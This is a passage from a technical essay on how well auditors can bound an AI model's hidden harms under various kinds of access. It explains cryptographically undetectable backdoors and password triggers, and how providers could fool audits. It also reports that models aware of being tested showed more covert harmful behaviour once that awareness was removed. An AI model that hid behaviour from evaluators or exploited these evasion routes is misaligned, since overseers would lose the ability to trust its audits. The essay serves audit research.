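Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 queries, and the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 audit inputs and 1 in 10 real inputs, always turning a harmless output into a bad one. Then *m* = 10,000, ε = 0.00001, δ = 0.1 and *L* = 1, so the minimum error is 0.025 × 0.905 ≈ 0.0226, or about 2.3 percentage points. This figure is conservative, since a more direct calculation replaces the 4 in the formula with a 2 and raises the minimum to about 4.5 points. That is close to the five-point error of an auditor who sees nothing unusual and guesses 5%, halfway between 0% and 10%.

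In this example, the trigger is 10,000 times as common in deployment as in the audit. Capping this ratio at 20 would rule out the example, limit δ to 0.0002, and reduce Srivastava's minimum error to about 0.00005.

More queries would also reduce the error. To have a probability of at least 1 − η that one or more queries contain the trigger, the auditor needs about

ln(1/η) / ε

queries. For 95% detection, η is 0.05 and the answer is about 300,000. At the GPT-6 Astra prices and query lengths used earlier, that would cost about $9,000. If the trigger worked only 70% of the time, the auditor would need about 430,000 queries to see at least one bad output. A trigger that appeared in one in a billion audit inputs would require about three billion queries, at a cost of around $90 million.

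If ε is exactly zero, the auditor has an identification problem that no number of queries can solve. If ε is tiny but positive, the error is technically sampling error, but an auditor with a limited query budget may not be able to tell the two cases apart.

### When the auditor chooses each query

A tester who knows that customers drive in snow can test the car in snow. Srivastava therefore also considers adaptive auditors, who can send any input and choose each one based on earlier replies.

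To make such choices useless, Srivastava defines the trigger with a randomly chosen hash function, which scrambles every input into a number between 0 and 1. An input is a trigger if its number is below ε. Whatever strategy the auditor follows, each new query has a chance of ε of being a trigger. The minimum error is then

(ε*L* / 4) × (1 − *m*ε)

With the numbers above, this is about 0.000002, or one ten-thousandth of the result for random queries.

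The bound is small because triggers scattered at random are also rare in deployment. On average, they make up a share ε of any fixed mix of inputs, including the mix that real users send. The hidden harm can be large only if triggers are much more common in real inputs than random scattering would make them.

Srivastava hides the triggers with a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Each input is a pair of numbers, and the pair is a trigger if applying the function to the second number gives the first. Someone with the key can make every input in deployment a trigger, so δ is 1. An auditor without the key and with realistic computing power has almost no chance of finding one. When the auditor can choose the queries, Srivastava's argument that a large deployment risk can stay hidden therefore depends on a cryptographic assumption.

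The result also requires that the auditor can't compute the function at all. Otherwise, the auditor could pick any second number, calculate the first from it and submit the pair. Srivastava states this condition, but it may not be sufficient. In RSA, the best-known function of this kind, 1 maps to 1 for every key, so an auditor could set off the trigger by submitting 1 and 1. The proof also needs a function whose outputs are impossible to guess.

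A password could defeat a black-box auditor without any of this cryptography. If the password is a random string of 20 letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. If the model replies normally to all the others, choosing queries cleverly won't help the auditor find it, yet people who know the password could put it in a tenth of real prompts. Srivastava's small bound for adaptive auditors doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the mix of real inputs doesn't depend on the trigger. Cryptography matters when there are many triggers, or when the auditor has seen some of them or can read the model's code.

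### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a trigger that someone has deliberately planted in a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company could secretly sell applicants a service that changes a few digits of their application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

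Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a backdoor can be undetectable to a black-box auditor. Their construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature on that message. It behaves like the original unless the signature is valid. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ.

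Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones, so a reported incident wouldn't lead auditors to other triggered inputs. Even someone who reads the classifier's code can't produce a working trigger, although they might notice the signature check and realise that a backdoor exists.

Goldwasser and colleagues also designed backdoors that someone with the complete model and its training data cannot detect, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. Unlike the signature-based backdoor, these are easy to copy once someone has seen a triggered input. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to networks that their builders have deliberately scrambled and describes versions for language models.

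The signature result assumes only that one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography assumes they do. The theorem shows that a malicious developer could plant such a backdoor, not that any commercial model contains one. Srivastava similarly warns that the bounds concern worst-case models, not typical ones.

Some ways of planting a trigger can't provide this kind of secrecy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn it too. Kaneko's experiments on four language models found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender could not reconstruct. These results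 don't help a black-box auditor who has no examples of the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that an auditor with white-box access can sometimes read part of a trigger phrase from the weights, and Srivastava shows that a good enough probe of the model's internals avoids the need to find triggers by chance.

A bank could also disable some triggers without finding them. If it rounded every requested amount to the nearest $100, it would erase a signal hidden in the last two digits. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a general version of this defence, which adds random noise to each input and averages the results. The defence works only if the noise is larger than the change the trigger makes, so an attacker who knows the amount of noise can plan a larger change.

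### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how well audits work by testing them on models with a known hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger gave auditors five levels of prior knowledge about their loyal models. At the first four levels, they used five fixed techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties, and collected 30 replies per technique from each model. At every level, they also ran 20 audits per model with Petri, an automated agent that holds whole conversations with a model.

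| What the auditor knew | Detection rate of fixed techniques | Result of Petri audits |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Behaviour never appeared |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Behaviour never appeared |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% | Behaviour never appeared |
| The politician | 0–17%, depending on technique and model | Largely indistinguishable from the original models |
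| Both the condition and the politician | 18% for the 7B model, in a separate test | Behaviour appeared in 40–50% of audits |

For each model, the zeros at a given level come from 150 replies, three to each of 50 prompts. If the replies were independent, the detection rate would be below 2%, but because each prompt was repeated, the upper bound is somewhat higher. Knowing the politician helped only a little, with the techniques succeeding in 21 of 450 attempts (about 5%) across the three main models.

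When the auditor knows both the condition and the politician, the test is an experiment on a suspected trigger and still needs a comparison. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed techniques on the 7B model with four other politicians' names and got apparent detections in 4% to 8% of replies, compared with 18% for the correct name.

An auditor could in principle test every combination of politician and condition. With 200 politicians, 100 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, that would take 400,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive even for a moderately broad list, and suggest starting with the most plausible threats.

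*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found higher detection rates in a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was correct in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which has the model continue many varied texts without the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Another of the best tools uses prefilled replies, which Anthropic's current models no longer accept.

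Many of these behaviours don't depend on a rare trigger. Some models flatter users or promote themselves in ordinary conversations, where the investigator can easily notice this behaviour. Using chat alone, the investigator identified an animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which behaviours the benchmark includes.

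*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes searching for backdoors without knowing the trigger by repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it as the next prompt. This flagged five of six backdoored models, though its recall was only 19%. Repeating the same prompt succeeded for 1 of 120 combinations of prompt and model.

Queries work much better on small models with few inputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra look for planted flaws in models that predicted stroke patients' outcomes from 25 clinical variables. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. One type of flaw affected a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients, so a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of them. Astra also received precise numerical predictions, which can reveal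 a shift too small to change a yes-or-no answer. But it raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their planned test. Most of those were real but small irregularities, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model.

These detection rates help an auditor interpret a search that finds nothing. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If the audit finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 4.5%. If the audit's detection rate is close to zero, as it was for the loyal models without knowledge of the politician, the chance stays at about 10%. To choose between these figures, the auditor has to judge which planted behaviours the real one would resemble, which can't be determined from the audit itself.

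### Checking inputs as they arrive

An auditor can look for signs of a trigger whenever someone uses the model, instead of searching for one before deployment. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) tests this on language models that classify text and briefly explain each choice. If a trigger has changed the category, the explanation may have little to do with the text. The method measures how many of the explanation's words come from the input and how similar the explanation is to any part of the input. It flags explanations that are unusually weakly connected to the input. To set the threshold, it needs 256 ordinary inputs but no examples of the trigger.

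Liu and Zou tested two models on five datasets with four types of trigger, which made 40 combinations. In 37 of them, at most 1.9% of triggered inputs both received the attacker's category and passed the check. In the worst case, 50.3% did. The method never flagged more than 3.7% of clean inputs on average.

The results were much worse when the attacker had also manipulated the explanations. Even with a threshold that flagged 10% of clean inputs, between 69% and 92% of triggered inputs received the attacker's category and were not flagged. A more demanding check, which asks the model for supporting quotations and tests them separately, reduced that share to between 46% and 63%. Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates".

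This kind of monitoring doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger, because the model's users supply it in their inputs. But the auditor needs access to live traffic, and most flags may be false. Suppose 1 in 10,000 real inputs contains a trigger, and the method flags 98% of those and 3% of the rest. Out of a million inputs, it would flag 98 triggered ones and about 30,000 clean ones, so only about 1 flag in 300 would be correct. But if the same unusual phrase kept appearing in the flagged inputs, the auditor could test it as a suspected trigger in an ordinary experiment.

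## From auditors' queries to users' experience

An audit describes the replies that the auditor received. Users may send a different mix of requests, use an app instead of the API, reach another version of the model, or get different treatment from the provider. Each difference adds uncertainty that repeating the same audit can't remove, though an auditor can often limit it with other information. The calculations below apply standard bounds to language models, and any numbers without a named source are illustrative.

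### A different mix of requests

Suppose an auditor tests a hiring model on three families of jobs. Using a white-coded name instead of a Black-coded one raises the callback rate by 0 in warehouse jobs, 0.03 in office jobs and 0.10 in sales jobs. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the shares of real applications in each family, the effect in use is

0 × *w*₁ + 0.03 × *w*₂ + 0.10 × *w*₃

An auditor who knows nothing about the shares can conclude only that the effect lies between 0 and 0.10. If the auditor knows that sales jobs make up at most 10% of applications, the upper bound falls to 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.037. The lower bound stays at 0, because every application might be for a warehouse job. An auditor who knew that the shares were exactly 70%, 25% and 5% could calculate the effect as 0.0125.

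If the auditor had sent the same number of applications in each family and reported the plain average, the result would have been 0.043. That is higher than the effect could be if sales jobs make up at most 10% of applications.

These bounds assume that the effect within each family is the same in use as in the audit. The effect for sales, for example, could differ if real applications are close to the cutoff more or less often than the auditor's. Some applications may also be for jobs that the auditor never tested, where the effect could be anything from −1 to 1. If 2% of applications are for such jobs, they could move the overall effect by up to about 0.02 in either direction.

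Data on shares can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in mid-October, analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude app were about elections or voting. On Election Day, less than three weeks after publication, the share was above 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If a model had an effect of 0.10 in election conversations and no effect in others, its average effect across all conversations would have risen from about 0.0005 to 0.005.

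The mix also includes how long users persist. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), McQue reported for NPR, the US public radio network, that chatbots were recommending candidates. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises how NPR tested this. Reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York. All five chatbots refused at first, but after two or three prompts, four gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, and none gave one to the independent. An audit that sent one question per conversation would have recorded only refusals.

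OpenAI objected that NPR's experiment was not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic had found that only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations included requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. So even if Claude answered every such request with a list, it would do so in about 1 conversation in 10,000. That figure is the right one for the average user, but NPR's test is more informative about people who keep asking for a recommendation.

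### The consumer app and the API

A consumer app can add a system prompt, filters, memories of earlier conversations and rules for choosing between models. It can also supply information the model lacks. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced that ChatGPT now included registration deadlines and polling places from the organisation Democracy Works. States United's *Intelligence Gaps* warns that users' account histories may shape the answers they get to election questions, and an auditor with a new account has no such history.

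The NPR report led to a dispute about this gap. A non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a study of seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude did worst, with errors in about a third of its answers. Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit said it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

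The auditor needs that comparison to bound the web error rate from the API results. The auditor can then bound the web rate by the API rate plus or minus the largest difference that the comparison doesn't rule out. If both error rates were about one-third and the testers had asked 100 questions through each interface, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 percentage points, so results described as "comparable" would be consistent with a web error rate as low as 20%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 680 questions through each.

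An effect is harder to carry over from the API to the app than a rate, because it is a difference between two rates and the app could change both. If the app can move each callback rate by at most 0.01, an effect of 0.03 in the API could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05 in the app. A filter that lowered both rates equally would leave the effect unchanged, but the auditor can't assume that the app changes them equally. A better solution is to run a smaller version of the paired experiment in the app.

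Even an audit of the app can become outdated. Bot Mutiny recounts that Anthropic told NPR it had recently changed Claude's default instructions in the app to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. States United's *AI and Elections* describes how Google AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links partway through a study, around 2 February 2026. It seemed to do this more for election questions than for others. An average over the whole study would describe neither version of the product, and an API test of the underlying model could have missed the change.

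### Which model answered

Providers can also update or replace the model itself without telling anyone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap test for such changes:

1. Send the single letter "x" repeatedly, ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's log probability in each period, and measure how far apart the two sets of averages are.
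4. Shuffle the replies between the periods many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

The averaging is necessary because identical requests to the same model return slightly different log probabilities. In tests on five open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Checking one API hourly for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $146 for a method that compares the text of replies. The researchers monitored 189 API endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected unannounced changes on 29 of them. The test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so a detection is a reason to repeat the audit but isn't evidence that the original result no longer holds.

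This method needs grey-box access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a black-box alternative that looks for prompts on which two or more tokens are almost equally likely. At a low temperature, even a tiny change to the model can alter which of these tokens it outputs. Because the method needs a low temperature, an auditor can't use it on the many Claude and GPT models that fix the temperature. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses the same ordinary-language prompts for every model, so the auditor doesn't have to search for new ones after each change.

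A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this that needs only the text of the replies and a copy of the model the provider claims to be using. The test scores each reply by how surprising its words are under the claimed model. Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for any shift common to the whole batch. The endpoint then fails if more replies remain extremely surprising than an honest provider's settings could plausibly explain.

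With 200 requests, the test wrongly failed each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When another model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. With 400 requests, it detected the substitution at least 96% of the time in 12 of them. A pass with 400 requests is therefore good evidence against 10% substitution by most of the models tested.

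Some substitutes are much harder to detect. When the provider replaced Qwen3.8-27B with one deployment of its predecessor and the replies were long, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when it affected a quarter of requests. One endpoint also failed the test in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, probably because it openly adds its own system prompt. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so an outsider can't use the method to check a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

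Substitution biases an audit when the choice of model depends on something that differs between auditors and users, such as the time of day or the type of account. If the provider instead sends a random 10% of all requests to a cheaper model, about 10% of the auditor's requests go there too, and the measured average is correct for users.

### When some traffic gets different treatment

Suppose an audit finds an effect of τ, but the system may handle a share π of real traffic differently. The effect on that share could be anything from −1 to 1, so the overall effect lies between

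(1 − π)τ − π and (1 − π)τ + π

With τ = 0.03 and π = 0.05, the range is −0.02 to 0.08, so the model might slightly favour Black-coded names overall, even though the audit found that it favours white-coded ones.

| Share that may be handled differently (π) | Overall effect if the audited effect is 0.03 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5% | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| 10% | −0.07 to 0.13 |
| 100% | −1 to 1 |

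The range excludes zero only if π is below about 2.9%. Its width is always 2π, however many queries the auditor sends.

The formula also covers updates. If traffic were steady over a year and a provider replaced the audited model after nine months, π would be 25%, and the average effect over the year would be between −0.23 and 0.27. The formula can also be combined with the bounds for the mix of jobs. If the effect on audited traffic is between 0 and 0.037 and π is 5%, the overall effect is between −0.05 and 0.085.

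The worst case is a provider that recognises the auditor. The provider may then treat everyone else's traffic differently, so π is close to 100% and the audit puts almost no limit on the effect in use. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators usually have to notify a platform before an audit, which gives it time to prepare. The paper cites two cases involving Meta. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in data the company had given them. In the other, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study. Neither case establishes that Meta meant to deceive anyone, but a bound has to allow for unintended differences too.

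### Using prior knowledge to detect manipulation

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study a platform that uses one model for its users and gives an auditor altered answers. The auditor checks whether the answers are fair, meaning that two groups have equal approval rates, and uses prior knowledge to judge whether they are plausible for a model doing this job.

A platform that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always pass the audit by choosing a set of answers that is both fair and plausible. At least one such set must exist, because otherwise the auditor would know the platform was unfair without an audit. A public test dataset therefore offers no protection against a platform that is willing to cheat.

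A private dataset of correct answers can help an auditor detect manipulated responses. Suppose the auditor submits 100 applications from men and 100 from women, and knows that 60 of the men and 40 of the women qualify. The platform's real model also approves 60 men and 40 women, but gets 10 individual decisions wrong. To make the approval rates equal, the platform approves another 20 women. It doesn't know the auditor's labels, so most of these changes are new errors, and the total number of errors rises to about 28, or 14% of decisions. If the auditor expects an unmanipulated model to get at most 12% wrong, the platform fails the plausibility check.

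This check works only because equal approval rates conflict with the correct answers. If 50 men and 50 women qualified, changing the answers to equalize the rates could bring the answers closer to the auditor's labels, and the check would detect nothing. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the chance of detection is zero when the auditor's labels are perfectly fair. Their method also needs correct answers, which exist for some tasks, such as predicting loan repayment, but often not for judgements such as whom to interview.

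A platform can also behave honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. Godinot's doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, considers a platform that keeps every answer it gave the auditor but is free to change the rest. Flexible models leave more room for such changes. In tests with four families of conventional models on three datasets, choosing the settings that left the most room usually reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on one dataset. Language models are far more flexible than any of these, so a promise to keep the audited answers unchanged would probably do very little to constrain the other answers.

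Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask the provider for the set of models it might switch to. The auditor uses a sample of the current model's decisions to estimate the gap in positive decisions between groups, then looks for models in the set with the same gap. A weak audit finds one such model, and a strong audit finds all of them. They prove that both are possible for any finite set, but not for every infinite one. A provider could therefore commit to a short list of updates that preserve the audited result. The guarantee holds only if the provider keeps that commitment, and it covers a gap between groups, not the causal effect of changing a name.

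### Queries the provider can't recognise

If the provider can't tell an auditor's queries from users' queries, it can't treat them differently. Suppose it handles 5% of user requests in some unusual way, and the auditor's requests are a random sample of the same kinds of request from the same kinds of account. About 5% of the auditor's requests will then get the unusual treatment. The measured average already includes the effect of that treatment, so the ±π term disappears.

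This requires realistic queries as well as undisclosed accounts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could detect specially constructed test prompts and send only those to the model it claims to be using. A provider could easily spot an hourly request for one token after the letter "x", or thousands of applications from one account that differ only in the name. The rank-based test uses ordinary user prompts instead. For each one, it ranks the API's reply among replies that the auditor generates with the claimed model. If the models are the same, the reply is equally likely to fall at any rank.

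Realistic queries can reduce statistical power. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the rank-based test to tolerate the same range of honest settings as their own test, it never detected 10% substitution by the main substitute models in their short-reply tests.

An auditor can also send the same prompts from a declared account and from undisclosed ones. With 1,000 prompts sent through each type of account and an approval rate near 50%, the margin of error on the difference in approval rates is about 4.4 percentage points. A larger difference would be evidence that the declared account is treated differently. A smaller one would show only that the average treatment is similar, since opposite changes to different prompts could cancel out.

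### Models that suspect a test

A model may respond differently to an audit even if its provider treats everyone the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A year earlier, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave figures of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. The tests may not be comparable, so these numbers don't give an exact trend. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind the institute's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

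The 96% figure measures how often the model suspects a test, but not whether that suspicion affects its behaviour. A model could suspect a test every time and still act exactly as it would with a real user. Testing for an effect requires changing the suspicion and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Hobbhahn reports that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. In those experiments, ordinary test results would have made the models look safer than they were. These findings don't establish the same effect in Mythos 5.2 or in a hiring model's treatment of names.

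If a model might behave differently when it suspects a test, the auditor's bounds widen because fewer observations are relevant. Suppose a model shows no harmful behaviour in 1,000 test runs and mentions a possible test in 960 of them. If suspicion makes no difference, all 1,000 runs count, and the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful behaviour is below 0.3%. If suspicion might suppress harmful behaviour and the model rarely suspects a test with real users, only the other 40 runs are informative, and the limit rises to 7.2%.

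Even those 40 runs may be misleading, because they may come from unusual scenarios and the model may have suspected a test without writing it down. If the auditor can't treat any of the runs as free of suspicion, the audit alone puts no upper limit on the rate in deployment. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to counter test awareness, both written and unwritten. An auditor without it can compare the model's behavior on obviously artificial prompts and realistic ones, but any difference might come from the content of the prompts rather than the model's suspicion.

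## How much each further kind of access narrows the bounds

An auditor who can negotiate for more than plain queries has to decide what to ask for. The table takes four worked examples from earlier sections and shows the interval after each kind of access is added to plain queries. A dash means the addition leaves the interval unchanged.

| Access | Share of loan decisions that a name flips | Effect of a hint through the reasoning | Effect of a name on callbacks in real use | Rate of bad outputs in real use, after 10,000 clean replies |
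|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain queries | 0.07 to 0.83 | −0.40 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.10 | 0% to 100% |
| Repeated queries | 0.33 to 0.77 | – | – | – |
| Token probabilities | 0.33 to 0.77 | – | – | – |
| Readable reasoning | – | −0.25 to 0.60 | – | – |
| Readable reasoning and prefilling | – | 0.25 | – | – |
| Exact traffic shares by job family | – | – | 0.0125 | – |
| 500 requests drawn at random from the logs | – | – | About 0.0125 | 0% to 0.6% |
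| Weights | 0.33 to 0.77, or one number if the sampler is known | 0.25 | – | – |

No single kind of added access narrows more than two of the four intervals. The weights, which companies guard most closely, don't narrow the intervals in the last two columns, because the missing information there is about what users send. They narrow the interval for the effect through the reasoning only because they let the auditor prefill. The table omits the average effect of the name on loan approvals because plain queries already identify it.

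### Additions that leave the model closed

Some useful kinds of further access reveal nothing about a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues count several of these as black-box access, including access to raw reasoning, versions of the model saved during training, and the option to switch off safety classifiers.

Switching off a classifier can recover missing outcomes. The screening model that refused 10% of applications would have approved between 54% and 64% if it had always answered. If a separate classifier caused those refusals, the auditor could resend the refused applications with the classifier off and replace the range with a single number. If the model itself refused, the provider could offer a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to avoid harmful answers. That is a different model, so the auditor would have to assume that it makes the same decisions as the deployed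 one.

Evaluators also need time. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time allows more queries and better-designed tests, but it narrows an interval only if the auditor uses it to collect a different kind of data.

### What token probabilities save

In the loan example, sending 50 applications 100 times under each name took 10,000 queries and cost about $300. If the model answers without reasoning, an auditor who can read the probability of "approve" needs only 100 queries, which would cost about $3. Reading the probabilities also avoids the chance differences that inflate the lower bound when an auditor counts replies.

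However, the interval is still 0.33 to 0.77, because even exact approval rates don't determine the share of flips.

Most of the saving disappears if the model reasons before answering. Suppose a model says yes 60% of the time and, after it reasons, its probability of answering yes is always either 99% or 1%. Reading that probability instead of counting answers would reduce the number of queries needed by only about 4%.

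### Patches and probes

White-box access can separate effects that prefilling can only measure together. In the hint example, activation patching could help show how much of the direct effect of 0.15 passes through activations at the words of the copied reasoning.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts something about the input, such as whether it contains a trigger. Srivastava calculates how many samples an auditor with a probe needs to estimate average harm in deployment. Here, ε is the error the auditor will accept and η is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggered inputs it flags plus the share of ordinary inputs it clears, minus 1. The auditor needs

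(18 / (γ²ε²)) × ln(12/η)

samples from deployment and the same number from the audit distribution. If the probe is right about 90% of each kind of input, γ is 0.8. With ε and η both at 0.05, the formula gives about 62,000 of each.

This looks like a large improvement on black-box testing, where an auditor may never encounter the trigger. But the improvement comes from the deployment samples, not the probe. If the auditor can send those samples to the model and score the replies, a plain average of the scores is enough. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives the number of samples needed for the same guarantee:

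ln(2/η) / (2ε²) = ln(40) / 0.005 ≈ 740

The method with the probe needs more than 80 times as many deployment samples. It also relies on the audit samples to show how harmful triggered inputs are. If the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 audit inputs, 62,000 samples would contain fewer than one triggered input on average.

The proof also contains a mistake in its correction for the probe's errors. Suppose 10% of inputs, in both the audit and deployment, contain a trigger that always causes harm, and the rest are harmless. With the probe above, Srivastava's estimate would settle at about 1% instead of 10%, no matter how many samples the auditor collected. The figure of 62,000 is therefore not a reliable guarantee.

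A probe is more useful for choosing which replies to read. The same probe would flag 90% of triggered inputs and 10% of ordinary ones, so if triggers are rare, human reviewers would have about a tenth as much to read.

Those accuracy figures have to come from triggers the auditor already knows about. If the probe might miss every example of an unknown trigger, a clean result puts no upper limit on the harm. Anthropic's interpretability team acknowledged a similar limitation in December 2026, saying that its tools for translating a model's internal activity into text contribute to the company's production monitors but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

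### Reading a trigger from the weights

An auditor with the weights can look for a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, from November 2026, describes a method for models that someone has fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular task:

1. Subtract the weights of the original model from those of the suspect model.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on that token.
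3. Make the same measurement on a few harmless fine-tuned versions of the original model, and calculate how unusual each token's score is in the suspect model.
4. Discard punctuation and short fragments, then report the token with the most unusual score.

The third step is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The raw rankings from two unrelated harmless versions had a correlation of 0.78.

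In one test, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens when the trigger phrase was "Quartz ledger:". Its top candidate was part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It also succeeded on 12 of 14 backdoors whose creators had left the early layers unchanged. The tests covered only small models and an artificial task, and an attacker who knows the method can evade it without weakening the backdoor.

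A successful scan gives the auditor a suspected trigger to test in an ordinary experiment. If the scan finds the word "ledger", the auditor can try likely phrases that contain it instead of searching trillions of combinations. A scan that finds nothing leaves the upper bound unchanged, because the model may contain a trigger that the method can't detect. For a commercial model, only the provider could supply the suspect weights, the original weights and the harmless versions.

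### Training data, logs and version records

Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce models that behave very differently, depending on the rest of the training process. Access to the training data alone therefore does not narrow any interval in the table, but it can help in choosing what to test. For instance, if someone planted a trigger by adding poisoned examples, those examples are in the data.

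Details of the training process can be useful in the same way. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led the company to reconsider. An auditor would still have needed to test the algorithm to measure the effect.

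Logs record how people use the model, which an auditor can't learn from any number of invented prompts. If the logs include the replies, the auditor can check those directly. Finding no bad outputs in 500 randomly chosen replies puts the rate below 0.6%, just as rerunning the requests would. The logged replies also reflect the filters, system prompts and model versions that users encountered. The auditor should choose the entries, since a provider that picked them could leave out the bad ones.

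Logs can't replace queries for a causal claim, because each real applicant appears under only one name. But the auditor can take real applications from the logs, change the names and send both versions to the model, which combines the real mix of applications with a controlled experiment.

Version records show which model handled which requests. In the earlier example of a model replaced after nine months, they would narrow the bounds on the effect over the year from [−1, 1] to [−0.23, 0.27]. If the auditor can also test the replacement, the bounds narrow to a single number.

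Records also help after something goes wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* describes a hypothetical financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Possible causes include poisoned training data, a tampered document in the assistant's database, instructions hidden in its input, and a model update. The firm using the assistant can check the assistant's logs and documents but not the training data. The provider can examine the training data, while a regulator with only black-box access has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour. The paper identifies how to prove a model's version reliably as an unsolved problem for outside investigators.

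### Proofs that use the owner's work

Another way to reduce the cost of an audit is to have the model's owner do most of the work and prove that it did so honestly. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, published in September, analyse such procedures. In the simplest one, the auditor wants to verify a claimed rate to within roughly *g*:

1. The auditor sends the owner about 1/*g*² randomly chosen inputs.
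2. The owner runs the model on all of them and returns the results.
3. The auditor checks that the average is close to the claimed rate.
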